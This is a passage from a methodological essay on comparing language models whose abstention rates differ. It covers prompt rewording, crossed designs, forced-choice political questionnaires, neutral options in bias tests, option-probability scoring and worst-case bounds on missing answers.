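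In describing their method, the researchers don't say which questions they used to try out the paraphrases. If they used the same 1,000 as in the main run, their choice of prompt was not independent of the data. With that many questions, luck could have added only a percentage point or two to the chosen paraphrase's abstention rate, so the overlap would matter much less than the choice of an extreme wording.

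### Scales from different prompts

Kumaran and colleagues compare the scale across all four models and suggest that the differences reflect how each model weighs errors against unnecessary abstentions. But only Gemma received a reworded prompt, so the gaps between its scale (0.66) and those of DeepSeek (1.05), Qwen (1.49) and GPT-4o (1.80) reflect differences in both model and wording.

| | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o | Qwen 80B | DeepSeek 671B |
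|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Reworded | Original | Original | Original |
| Threshold coefficient | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Confidence coefficient | −0.040 | −0.058 | −0.051 | −0.027 |
| Scale | 0.66 | 1.80 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| T\* at 80% confidence, as published | 54% | 46% | 67% | 76% |
| T\* at 80% confidence, average difficulty | 62% | 43% | 70% | 96% |

The scale is the ratio of the confidence coefficient to the threshold coefficient, ignoring the sign. GPT-4o's two coefficients come from a larger fit with extra predictors, so their ratio does not exactly equal its scale. Gemma's confidence coefficient is between those of DeepSeek and Qwen, but its threshold coefficient is nearly twice the next largest. If Gemma's threshold coefficient had been about the same size as GPT-4o's, with the same confidence coefficient, its scale would have been about 1.2.

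The selection rule may have produced this pattern. The researchers chose the paraphrase with the most abstention at the highest threshold, which favored a large threshold coefficient, and they later divided by that coefficient. Gemma's low scale could therefore come from the prompt search, even if Gemma gives its own confidence as much weight as other models do. But Gemma may also respond strongly to the threshold under every wording it follows.

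The researchers probably have the data to check, since their plot covers all 20 paraphrases across the range of thresholds. They could fit the decision model separately to each of the 13 paraphrases that passed 80% to see whether the scale stays near 0.66. They could also run the chosen prompt on the other three models to see whether their scales fall. The original prompt can't give a useful scale for Gemma, because dividing by a threshold coefficient near zero produces a huge and unstable number.

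The last two rows of the table show how much the published values of T\* change once they include the difficulty term. For Gemma, the term adds 0.778 / 0.060 × 0.66, or nearly 9 points, so at 80% confidence Gemma is 18 points too cautious instead of 26. DeepSeek's value changes most, but the order of the four models stays the same.

When Llama 3.1 70B rarely abstained in the second phase, Kumaran and colleagues left it out of the analysis instead of rewording its prompt. Their conclusion that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore covers the models that abstained readily, plus one that did so in the fourth phase after a search for a better prompt. With a different prompt, Llama might have shown the same pattern, or it might have been the exception. Even with the original prompt, its 4% abstention rate amounts to 40 abstentions, enough for a rough check of whether Llama abstained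 where it had been least confident.

### One prompt, tuned prompts or every prompt

An evaluator can give every model the same prompt, find a suitable prompt for each model, or run every wording on every model. Using a single prompt keeps the instructions the same and suits a buyer who will use that prompt in practice. But the same wording may be clearer to some models than to others, as Gemma's case shows.

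Tuning the prompts can show whether each model can do the task under some wording, and one success is enough to show that. Gemma's success with its second prompt is therefore good evidence that it can combine a stated threshold with its confidence. Tuned prompts are a poor basis for comparing the size of an effect across models. The comparison is fairer if every model, including those that worked at the first attempt, gets the same number of candidate wordings and the same selection rule, but Kumaran and colleagues searched for another wording only for Gemma.

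An evaluator can separate the effects of model and wording by running every wording on every model, which is called a crossed design. The table shows invented abstention rates, in percent, for two models given three wordings of the same instruction.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 66 | 54 | 60 |
| Model B | 10 | 56 | 54 | 40 |
| Mean | 35 | 61 | 54 | 50 |
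| Gap (A minus B) | 50 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Interaction for Model A | +15 | −5 | −10 | 0 |

Each rate is the sum of four parts:

rate = overall mean + model effect + wording effect + interaction

The overall mean abstention rate is 50%. Model A averages 60%, so its model effect is +10 points, and Wording 1 averages 35%, so its wording effect is −15 points. With only these two effects, Model A would abstain on 50 + 10 − 15 = 45% of questions under Wording 1. It abstains on 60%, and the extra 15 points are the interaction, the effect specific to this pairing of model and wording. Model B's interactions are the same size with opposite signs.

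An evaluator who used only Wording 1 would report a gap of 50 points, and one who used only Wording 3 would find no gap. An evaluator who gave each model the wording under which it abstained most would use Wording 2 for both and report a gap of 10 points. The average gap is 20 points, but the three gaps vary so much that its standard error is about 15 points, so these data can't establish that Model A abstains more under wordings of this kind. If the gap had been 20 points under every wording, the average would have been the same, but the evidence that Model A abstains more would have been much stronger.

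Adding questions would make each rate in the table more precise, but it wouldn't reduce the variation between wordings. Messing found the same problem in confidence intervals that ignore the choice of prompt and judge. As the number of items grows, the intervals narrow around a value that depends on those choices, and they contain the true value less often. In the invented example, bringing the standard error down to 5 points would take about 28 wordings. Real models may vary less between wordings, and a small pilot would show how many a study needs.

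If each cell of the table contains one run, the interaction also includes any randomness in the replies. *JudgeSense* makes the same point about judges that disagree with themselves on an identical prompt. A few repeated runs measure this noise, but they don't replace testing more wordings. In Kishore's simulated example, repeated runs of a single prompt on a single model agreed almost perfectly, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Reliability was 0.74 when the choice of prompt and model counted as a source of error. Five runs of the same configuration raised it to 0.78, while two prompts on each of two models gave 0.88 with one fewer call.

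A crossed design with six wordings, four thresholds, 300 questions and four models would need 28,800 replies, fewer than the roughly 43,000 used in the main runs of the fourth phase of Kumaran and colleagues' study. A model that fails to engage under most of the wordings should stay in the table with its low rates, because dropping it would hide the interaction the design is meant to detect.

### A real crossed table

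*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, by Maiti and Chowdhury, provides real data of this kind on output format. The researchers gave eight small open models 4,000 news items to sort into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with the category, a supporting excerpt and three key phrases. They used a base prompt and three paraphrases with the same requirements. For four of the models, the table gives the percentage of replies from which the researchers could extract valid JSON, averaged over three runs.

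| | Base | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| Llama 3 8B | 95 | 15 | 28 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99 | 31 | 98 | 31 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38 | 29 | 89 | 14 |

The effect of a paraphrase depends on the model. Paraphrase 2 made Llama fail on most items but gave Olmo its best result, while Paraphrase 3 worked well for Llama and made Qwen fail. A comparison using Paraphrase 2 would put Qwen 70 points ahead of Llama, and one using Paraphrase 3 would put Llama 65 points ahead. Averaged over the four prompts, Qwen leads Llama by about 6 points. With each model's best wording, Mistral, Llama and Qwen all reach at least 96%, so tuning the prompt for each model would make the three look almost identical.

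Random variation doesn't explain the failures of Llama and Qwen. When Maiti and Chowdhury ran the base prompt three times, Qwen was consistent in producing extractable JSON on 98% of items and Llama on 90%. Olmo was consistent on only 35%, so its row is harder to interpret.

The models' labels changed much less across prompts than the format of their replies did. Qwen's label under each paraphrase matched its label under the base prompt on 94% to 95% of news items, and Llama's did on 83% to 94%. An evaluator who counted unreadable replies as abstentions would conclude that Llama abstained far more often under Paraphrase 1, although it still gave most items the same label. The models are small and the task is easy, so the effect may not be the same size in larger models.

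### How much wording matters elsewhere

Messing cites early work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting choices alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy. In more recent results, sensitivity to wording varies widely with the task.

In *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models*, Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026) had three models simulate the behavior of people who inject drugs. Each model received 224 personal profiles, once with stable housing and once with homelessness, and predicted outcomes such as overdoses and syringe sharing. The researchers then repeated the predictions with a paraphrased prompt and checked whether homelessness changed each outcome in the same direction as before. Across nine outcomes, the direction agreed in 93.3% of cases for DeepSeek-V3.2, 82.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 57.3% for GPT-OSS-120B.

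For single outcomes, agreement ranged from 32.1% with GPT-OSS to 100% with DeepSeek, both for overdoses. DeepSeek's score is less impressive than it looks, because it had predicted zero overdoses for every profile under the original prompt. Stability is useful only if the model also responds to what the evaluator is varying. Abstention studies can have the same problem, since a model that always or never abstains is perfectly stable under any paraphrase.

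The percentages overstate some of the disagreement, because many of the predicted effects were tiny and a tiny effect can easily change sign. When asked directly which way each relationship runs, the models gave answers that agreed across wordings 87.5% to 96.9% of the time. A model can therefore state a relationship consistently without reproducing it consistently in its behavior. Because the study used only one paraphrase, it can't show whether GPT-OSS is unstable in general or had trouble with that wording.

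At the other extreme, Messing found that average accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. In a test of how three judges rated the safety of other models' replies, wording on its own explained less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall score, but the interaction between wording and judge explained 12.4%. Wording shifted individual judges' ratings in different directions, so an evaluator who looked only at the average over judges would have concluded that it made no difference.

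Accuracy on a test like MMLU may be a poor guide to abstention. A model that knows the answer can pick the right option under almost any phrasing of the request, but whether it should withhold that answer depends entirely on the instruction, so a change of wording can affect abstention more. The large effect of Moon's paraphrases on small models fits this explanation.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

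Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how evaluators score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they first scored the open models by comparing the probabilities of the listed options. Gemma 2's accuracy then ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether Gemma's written replies matched the right answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

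The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with 12 templates and such a small standard deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit. The larger conclusion does not depend on that figure, because the model rankings also became more stable across templates. The average correlation between rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models.

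A judge isn't always necessary. On a set of maths problems, where the researchers' parser recognized equivalent expressions, the rankings were about as stable with the parser as with the judge. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts even when the rewording should make no difference. An evaluator who uses a judge should therefore keep the judge's prompt fixed while varying the models' prompt.

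Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to wording is largely an artifact of scoring, but their human check supports a more limited claim. People marked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and every reply had the same mark on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the model was right. These changes can cancel out in average accuracy, but they still matter to an evaluator who wants to know which questions a model skips.

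Bad parsing is unlikely to explain Gemma's change in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, because Gemma's replies under both prompts were too short to leave much room for an abstention in an unexpected form. In a test with free-text replies, the evaluator should read a sample from each combination of model and prompt wording before attributing a difference to the prompt. If a paraphrase has only moved "I don't know" from the first line of the reply to the last, the parser needs changing.

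## Removing the option to abstain

An evaluator can make every model answer instead of rewording the instruction to abstain. A forced-choice prompt tells the model that it must pick one of the listed answers. A milder method deletes only the "don't know" option from the prompt. The evaluator can also ignore what the model writes and take the option letter to which it gives the highest probability, which always produces an answer.

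When removing the option to abstain works, every model answers every question, so none gains by skipping the hard ones. This method suits tests of factual knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues' first phase, which had no option to abstain, gave four directly comparable accuracies. Guessing inflates these figures, but the correction used for the true/false logic problems also works here. With four options, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, where k is the share of answers a model knows. DeepSeek's accuracy of 67.7% implies that k is about 57%, and Gemma's 55.1% implies about 40%. The correction widens the gap from 13 points to 17 but can't change the order of the models, because it applies the same increasing function to each accuracy. The values of k are rough, since a model can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer.

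Questions of opinion are harder to force, because they have no right answer against which to check a guess.

### The Political Compass Test

The main objection to forced answers comes from Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, who studied the Political Compass Test. This online questionnaire places people on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). It has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral choice. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), the researchers found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

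Röttger and colleagues first gave the test to ten models with the four options listed but no instruction to choose one. They then added four increasingly forceful instructions. The first told the model to answer only with the label, and the second told it that it had to pick one of the four options. The third added that the user would lose their job if the model didn't comply, and the fourth added that the user's grandmother would also die.

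| Models | Valid answers without forcing | Effect of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | None | Almost none |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | None, and 1 of 62 | At least 80.6% valid |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45.2% | Plain instructions helped, but threats backfired |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 75.8% | 100% valid with all four instructions |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71.0% | The mildest instruction worked best |
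| Zephyr 7B | None | The mildest instruction worked best |

The same forced-choice prompt could therefore produce a nearly complete set of answers from GPT-3.5 and almost none from GPT-4. Like an instruction to abstain, a forced-choice prompt depends on how well the model follows instructions, so it may not remove the confound.

The researchers also read 100 of the invalid replies to the unforced prompt, ten from each model. In 95 of them, the model stressed that it could not hold an opinion. Even so, 63 of the 100 replies argued both sides of the proposition and 22 argued one side, while only 6 refused to answer. Forcing a model to answer a factual question may reveal a best guess it had withheld, but a model that argues both sides of a proposition may have no preferred side to reveal. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes no side by default, the side it takes when forced is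 weak evidence about the model.

The forced answers were also unstable. For the two models that complied most, Mistral 7B v0.1 and a version of GPT-3.5, the researchers tried ten paraphrases of the opening question. Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 to 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". Each model's position on the compass moved farther than the distance between the test website's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every paraphrase, so the instability undermines claims about their exact positions much more than those about their general direction.

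In a final experiment, the two models wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in writing, and Mistral did the same on 23. No proposition changed in the other direction. This one-sided pattern suggests that at least one of the formats pushes models towards a particular answer regardless of the subject. But the writing prompts also demanded a clear stance, so the experiment compares two kinds of forced answer. It does not show what the models would have written if they had not been required to take a stance.

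### Newer models mostly comply

More recent models rarely fail to choose an answer. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used a forced-choice version of the same test with 11 paraphrases. In English, only 0.3% to 1.8% of replies were unusable, and the larger Qwen3 models gave almost no unusable replies in most languages. Persian was the hardest language for every model. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave political questionnaires to six models in April 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and excluded the 5.5% to 6.8% of replies that could not be parsed.

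High compliance leaves few answers missing, but it doesn't show what the answers mean. It may even make this uncertainty easier to overlook, because a model with no stable view can now complete the whole questionnaire.

Researchers also disagree about how forcing a choice distorts the results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which cultural effects grew stronger without closed choices and another in which answers were fairly consistent across formats.

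Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues examined this more thoroughly in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), giving the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order. Most models leaned left-libertarian on average, as in earlier work, but the wording of the instruction, the language and the answer format all considerably affected their scores.

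The researchers also reconstructed the test's scoring formula and used it to calculate how a model that ignores the propositions would score. On axes that run from −10 to +10, a model that always picks the first option, "strongly disagree", scores 0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which would look quite authoritarian. Averaging over reversed orders of the options and labels moves this model to the exact centre, where random guessing also ends up. A score near the centre could therefore mean moderate views or no views at all. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, scored exactly as a model that ignored the propositions would. Anyone who forces answers should calculate the always-first and random baselines before interpreting a score.

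A model that is not allowed to abstain might use one of the permitted answers as a substitute. In the Swiss referendum study described earlier, which allowed only yes or no, Barmettler found that two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Barmettler attributes this to an aversion to change. But a "no" leaves the law as it is, so it may also have been the closest available answer to an abstention. Repeating the questions with "abstain" as a third option would help distinguish these explanations.

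### Neutral options in tests of social bias

Tests of social bias often use questions that nobody could answer fairly, such as whether a school should hire Mary or James when the prompt gives no information about either. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues put such questions to ten open-weight models, asking them to choose between two groups and, separately, to answer yes or no about one group at a time. They ran both versions with and without a neutral option, which was "Prefer not to answer" for comparisons and "Skip" for single judgments.

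The measure of bias is the parity gap, which is 0 when a model favors both groups equally and 100 when it always favors the same one. The table gives averages for questions about gender, calculated from the published figures for each of the ten models.

| Test | Neutral replies, one group at a time | Neutral replies, comparing | Gap when comparing, no neutral option | Gap when comparing, neutral option |
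|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (questions with missing information) | 34% | 95% | 23 | 12 |
| DiscrimEvalGen (who should get a benefit) | 3% | 87% | 26 | 19 |
| StereoSet (which sentence is odder) | 1% | 6% | 59 | 60 |
| RedditBias (which sentence is odder) | 2% | 20% | 72 | 76 |
| DecodingTrust (who wrote a toxic sentence) | 20% | 29% | 89 | 94 |

The models used the neutral option far more when comparing groups, especially on the first two tests. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the option had only a marginal effect on bias. They also say it rarely moved the gap by more than 5 points, but in their own results the gap moved by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and test, including nine of the ten on BBQ.

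The drop on BBQ doesn't prove that the models became fairer, though, because the formula gives a prompt a gap of zero if all of a model's replies to it are neutral. The version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs chose the neutral option in 99.5% of its BBQ replies. With 25 replies to each prompt, at most about 14% of the prompts can have received any definite answers, and the rest counted as zero. For the overall gap to be 8 points, the gap on the prompts with definite answers must have averaged about 60 points or more. When the model had to choose every time, its gap was 24. The higher figure doesn't show that the neutral option increased the model's bias, because it presumably gave definite answers on the prompts where its bias was strongest.

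This example helps explain why the rate of neutral replies is a poor measure of fairness. That rate shows how often a model declines to choose, while the parity gap depends on which way the model leans when it does choose. Marcuzzi and colleagues ranked the models on both measures. When the models compared groups on BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, the two rankings were unrelated, with correlations of −0.09 and 0.07 (1 is perfect agreement). Nearly every model chose the neutral option most of the time on these tests, so their rates of neutral replies differed little. In the other eight combinations of test and question type, the correlations were modest but statistically significant, from 0.34 to 0.55.

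Forced choices in this study were not simply random, even when a model claimed that they were. Marcuzzi and colleagues used keywords to find replies in which a model described its choice as random, then checked whether it favored the same group after they swapped the two options. Random choices would favor the same group half the time, but in 45 of the 50 combinations of model and test, the models did so more than 55% of the time. Forcing a choice therefore revealed a real preference, but on BBQ the same models almost always declined to choose when they could. The forced result is thus better evidence of how they would behave in a hiring tool that allows only two answers than in an ordinary conversation.

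### Rankings that reverse with the format

Removing the whole list of options can have the opposite effect of removing only the neutral one, because a model that writes freely can abstain in its own words. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber tested this by asking three small models the same 180 BBQ questions with missing information, once with a list that included "unknown" and once with no list.

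The bias score on these questions is the share the model answers, multiplied by how far those answers lean towards the stereotype. The lean is 0 if stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers are equally common, and 100 if all are stereotyped. The lean rows below are calculated from the other figures.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With options: "unknown" replies | 63.5% | 50.1% | 79.0% |
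| With options: lean of the other replies | 45 | 31 | 51 |
| With options: bias score | 16.4 | 15.7 | 10.8 |
| Free text: "unknown" replies | 97.5% | 80.8% | 66.3% |
| Free text: lean of the other replies | 56 | 41 | 27 |
| Free text: bias score | 1.4 | 7.9 | 9.2 |

Mistral had the highest bias score with answer options and the lowest in free text, while Gemma went from lowest to highest. Mistral's score fell because it abstained on almost everything. Its few remaining answers leaned at least as far towards the stereotype as before, though there were only about 90 of them in 3,600 replies. Gemma answered more often in free text, but its answers leaned less towards the stereotype.

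A forced-choice prompt might produce yet another order. If each model had answered every question with the lean it showed in the version with options, Gemma would score 51, Mistral 45 and Llama 31. This assumes that each model would lean as far on the questions it skipped as on those it answered, which is doubtful, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the abstention rate.

The exact free-text figures are less certain than the reversal, because another language model sorted the replies and counted refusals and a few irrelevant replies as "unknown" along with real doubt. Merzlyakova and colleagues therefore say that the lower scores show less measured bias, but may not reflect less underlying bias. They also caution that larger models may respond differently to the format.

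### When the model would have written something else

Reading option probabilities avoids both refusals and parsing. The evaluator gives the model a question with lettered options and records the probability that its reply would begin with each letter. These probabilities rarely add up to 1, because the reply could begin with many other words, so the evaluator rescales them:

share of A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D))

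The rescaling removes any sign that the model would have abstained. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of beginning its reply with "As an AI" and a 1% chance of beginning with a letter (0.1% for A, 0.2% for B, 0.6% for C and 0.1% for D). After rescaling, C has 60%. If C stands for "agree", the model appears to agree fairly firmly with a statement that it would almost always have declined to comment on.

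*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the answer letter each of six models rated most probable with the model's written reply, using 414 questions from US opinion surveys. For Llama 2 7B, the two disagreed on up to 66.2% of the questions, and up to 51.4% of the written replies were refusals. They disagreed much less often for Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 7B also refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, so its written replies received no points there, although a score could still be calculated from its option probabilities.

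A firmer format instruction usually made the two measures agree more often, but an example of the format could reduce agreement. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", Llama 2 70B's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that the more often the two measures disagree, the less accurate and less stable the option probabilities are compared with the written answers.

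These models are old, and newer ones may begin with a letter more reliably when told to. But the method is still in use, and Debevc and colleagues relied on it for their main results. They also tried having the models write an answer first and then choose the option that matched it, which systematically changed the scores. The size of that change is uncertain because only 12 pairs of prompts per model matched exactly between the two methods.

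Averaging over different orders of the options doesn't make option probabilities a measure of opinion either. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on questions from a US census survey. Many models favored whichever answer was labeled A. Averaging over orders brought the answers close to an even split, whatever the question. Such a model would seem most similar to whichever group of people was most evenly divided.

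Written replies can produce the same false moderation if the evaluator handles abstentions badly. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025), Shen, Singh and colleagues divided each reply without a valid option equally among all the options. If a model picks "strongly agree" in three of five replies and abstains in the other two, this rule gives "strongly agree" 70% and each of the three other options 10%, so the model appears to disagree some of the time even though it never did. Shen and colleagues also found that written replies, option probabilities and the probabilities of whole answers all varied considerably with the prompt, so no scoring method removes the need to test several wordings.

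An evaluator who uses option probabilities should record the total probability of the option letters before rescaling. A total near 1 means the model would probably have picked a letter anyway. A low total means it would have started its reply with something else, and a sample of written replies can show whether it would have abstained or only opened with a phrase such as "The answer is".

### Choosing a design

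To compare models' knowledge, the evaluator should remove the option to abstain for every model and score every question. A study of self-knowledge also needs a second run with the option restored, as in the study by Kumaran and colleagues.

To learn what users will read when they ask about abortion or taxes, the evaluator should let the models answer in their own words and count two-sided replies and refusals as results. Forcing an answer would discard the behavior under study. Röttger and colleagues recommend using tests that resemble a particular use and limiting conclusions to that use. By the same reasoning, a forced choice is the right test for software that will force a choice, such as a program that must rank two job applicants.

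Forced answers are also useful for detecting a change in one model. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) uses option probabilities on the Political Compass Test to see whether fine-tuning shifted models' politics. A bias towards a particular letter or towards agreement matters less in this comparison if it is about the same before and after fine-tuning. The total probability of the letters is worth checking in both versions, because fine-tuning could also change how readily a model picks an option.

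Comparing the opinions of different models is the hardest case. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the forced format as a consistent and practical way to compare many models, but limits its conclusions to positions on that test. The format is reasonable for a broad claim that holds when the wording and option order change, such as that most models lean left on this questionnaire. It gives much weaker support for ranking two models whose scores differ by a point. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs multiple-choice questions with free-text ones, because multiple-choice answers are easier to compare and free-text answers are closer to ordinary use. If a model takes the same side in both, the forced answer is more credible. If it picks "agree" when forced but gives both sides in free text, the evaluator should report both results and not treat the forced answer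 as the model's real opinion.

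## Comparing models whose abstention rates still differ

Two models may still differ in coverage after evaluators reword the prompt or remove the option to abstain. Many evaluators then score each model only on the questions it answered, so the two scores are based on different sets of questions.

Suppose a study measures a trait, such as leaning left or choosing a stereotype, and a model would show it on half of all questions if it answered everything. The model answers 80% of the questions on which it would show the trait and 40% of the others. Its coverage is 60%, and the trait appears in 40 of every 60 answers, or 67% instead of 50%. In general,

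share among answered − share among all = Cov(trait, answered) / coverage

The covariance, Cov, measures how much more often the trait and an answer occur together than they would if unrelated. Here it is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.10, and dividing by 0.60 gives the gap of 17 points. The same covariance causes a larger distortion at lower coverage.

Evaluators can rarely check the size of this gap, because they don't have the missing answers. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, derived the same formula for a related problem in which they had all the data. They edited a step in a model's written reasoning and checked whether its final answer changed accordingly. Some researchers analyze only the questions a model got right, but Pan and Pan used arithmetic tasks that they could score whether the model got them right or wrong.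 Leaving out the wrong answers raised the scores of all four models they tested, including GLM-5.3's by 7.4 points.

### More answers or different answers

When two models differ in how often they show a trait, simple algebra can separate the effect of answering more often from a change in the answers themselves. Let A be the chance that a model answers, L the chance that an answer shows the trait, and S the chance that the model gives an answer with the trait. Then S = A × L, and the difference between model 0 and model 1 is exactly

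ΔS = L₀ × ΔA + A₁ × ΔL

The first term is the part due to a change in how often the model answers, and the second is the part due to a change in its mix of answers.

Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, applied this split to versions of Qwen3.8-27B. Han trained the model to write shorter, plainer Korean replies; the training had nothing to do with bias or abstention. Han then gave it 8,139 questions from KoBBQ, a Korean test of social bias. The questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the correct reply is always "unknown".

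| | Base model | First style-trained model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered (A) | 18.59% | 19.93% | +1.339 |
| Stereotyped share of answers (L) | 86.2% | 86.6% | +0.4 |
| Stereotyped answers among all questions (S) | 16.02% | 17.26% | +1.241 |

The first term is 0.8619 × 1.339, or 1.154 points, which leaves 0.087 points for the second. About 93% of the rise in stereotyped answers therefore came from answering more often.

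To test whether any training on these prompts would have had this effect, Han trained control models on the same 519 prompts with the same procedure, but with the original long replies as targets. Han trained three models of each kind, using different random seeds. The style-trained models answered 0.5 to 1.3 points more often than the base model, and the controls answered 1.4 to 1.6 points less often. The average difference between the two groups was 2.3 points, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.6. A single run is weaker evidence, since the intervals for two of the three style-trained models' changes from the base model included zero.

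Two further sets of controls did not show which feature of the style caused the rise. The first used the long replies cut short, and the second used short replies that still expressed doubt. With the second set, the change in answer rate ranged from −2.5 to +1.7 points depending on the seed.

Han made seventeen comparisons between the base model and a trained version, including versions trained for safety or to give financial warnings. The first term ranged from −13.42 to +1.47 points, and the second from 0.00 to 0.45. Such a shift may not require training. When Han stored one model's weights in a more compressed format, its answer rate rose by 3.1 points and its rate of stereotyped answers by 2.9. This was a single run, but it suggests that two hosts of the same model could get different bias results if they store its weights in different formats.

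It is tempting to conclude that training left the model's preference for stereotypes unchanged. Han warns against this, because L describes a different set of questions for each version. The second term can also be small for a purely arithmetic reason. It multiplies the change in L by A₁, and these models rarely answer. After safety training, the model answered only 7.2% of the questions, and L was 93.0%, almost 7 points above the base model. Multiplied by 7.2%, that becomes about half a point. (Han's figure is 0.45, from the slightly smaller set of questions on which both models gave readable replies.)

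The split also depends on which model comes first. An equally exact version, ΔS = L₁ × ΔA + A₀ × ΔL, uses the base model's higher answer rate in the second term and gives about 1.3 points. It is therefore worth calculating both versions and reporting ΔL itself.

### What happened to the same questions

Han's question-by-question results show why L rose after safety training. The table compares the answers to each question before and after safety training was added to the style-trained model. A counter-stereotyped answer names the person who does not fit the stereotype.

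| Style-trained model's reply | Stereotyped after safety training | Counter-stereotyped | Abstained | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped (1,397) | 517 | 10 | 827 | 43 |
| Counter-stereotyped (223) | 7 | 30 | 168 | 18 |
| Abstained (6,519) | 11 | 0 | 6,421 | 87 |

Safety training turned 59% of the stereotyped answers and 75% of the counter-stereotyped answers into abstentions. The stereotyped share of answers therefore rose from 86% to 93%, although the model gave fewer than half as many stereotyped answers as before. Only 11 of the stereotyped answers it gave after training were to questions on which the earlier version had abstained. Researchers who reported only the stereotyped share of answers would conclude that safety training had made the model more biased.

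S avoids this problem because it counts every question, so it is the right measure of how many stereotyped answers users would see. It does not show how the model would have answered the questions it skipped. To estimate those answers, an evaluator has to make an assumption or accept a range instead of a single figure.

### Worst-case bounds

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each one narrows the range of possible results. The four methods here are therefore ordered from fewest assumptions to most.

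| Method | What it assumes | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Nothing about the missing answers | A range for each model |
| Questions both models answered | Those questions can stand for the ones of interest | A difference on the shared questions |
| Equal coverage | One confidence measure ranks both models' answers about equally well | Error rates at the same coverage |
| A model of the abstentions | The statistical model is right | An estimate for all questions |

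An evaluator can compute worst-case bounds by assuming first that the model would have shown the trait on none of the questions it skipped, and then on all of them. If c is coverage and p is the share of answers with the trait, the true share lies between c × p and c × p + (1 − c).

Suppose one model has 60% coverage and shows the trait in 70% of its answers. The lower bound is 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%, and the upper bound is 42% + 40%, or 82%. A second model has 95% coverage and shows the trait in 50% of its answers, so its range is 47.5% to 52.5%. The first model's range contains the second's, so we can't tell which model has the higher overall rate, even though the rates among their answers differ by 20 points.

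The evaluator can also calculate what would reverse the order. The first model showed the trait on 70% of the questions it answered, and it could fall behind only if it would have shown the trait on fewer than 26% of those it skipped. Readers can then judge whether that is likely.

The width of the range equals the share of missing answers, so the method is not very informative when coverage is low. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing data in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too conservative. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defends reporting such ranges, arguing that people can agree more easily on conclusions from weak assumptions than on precise figures from strong ones.

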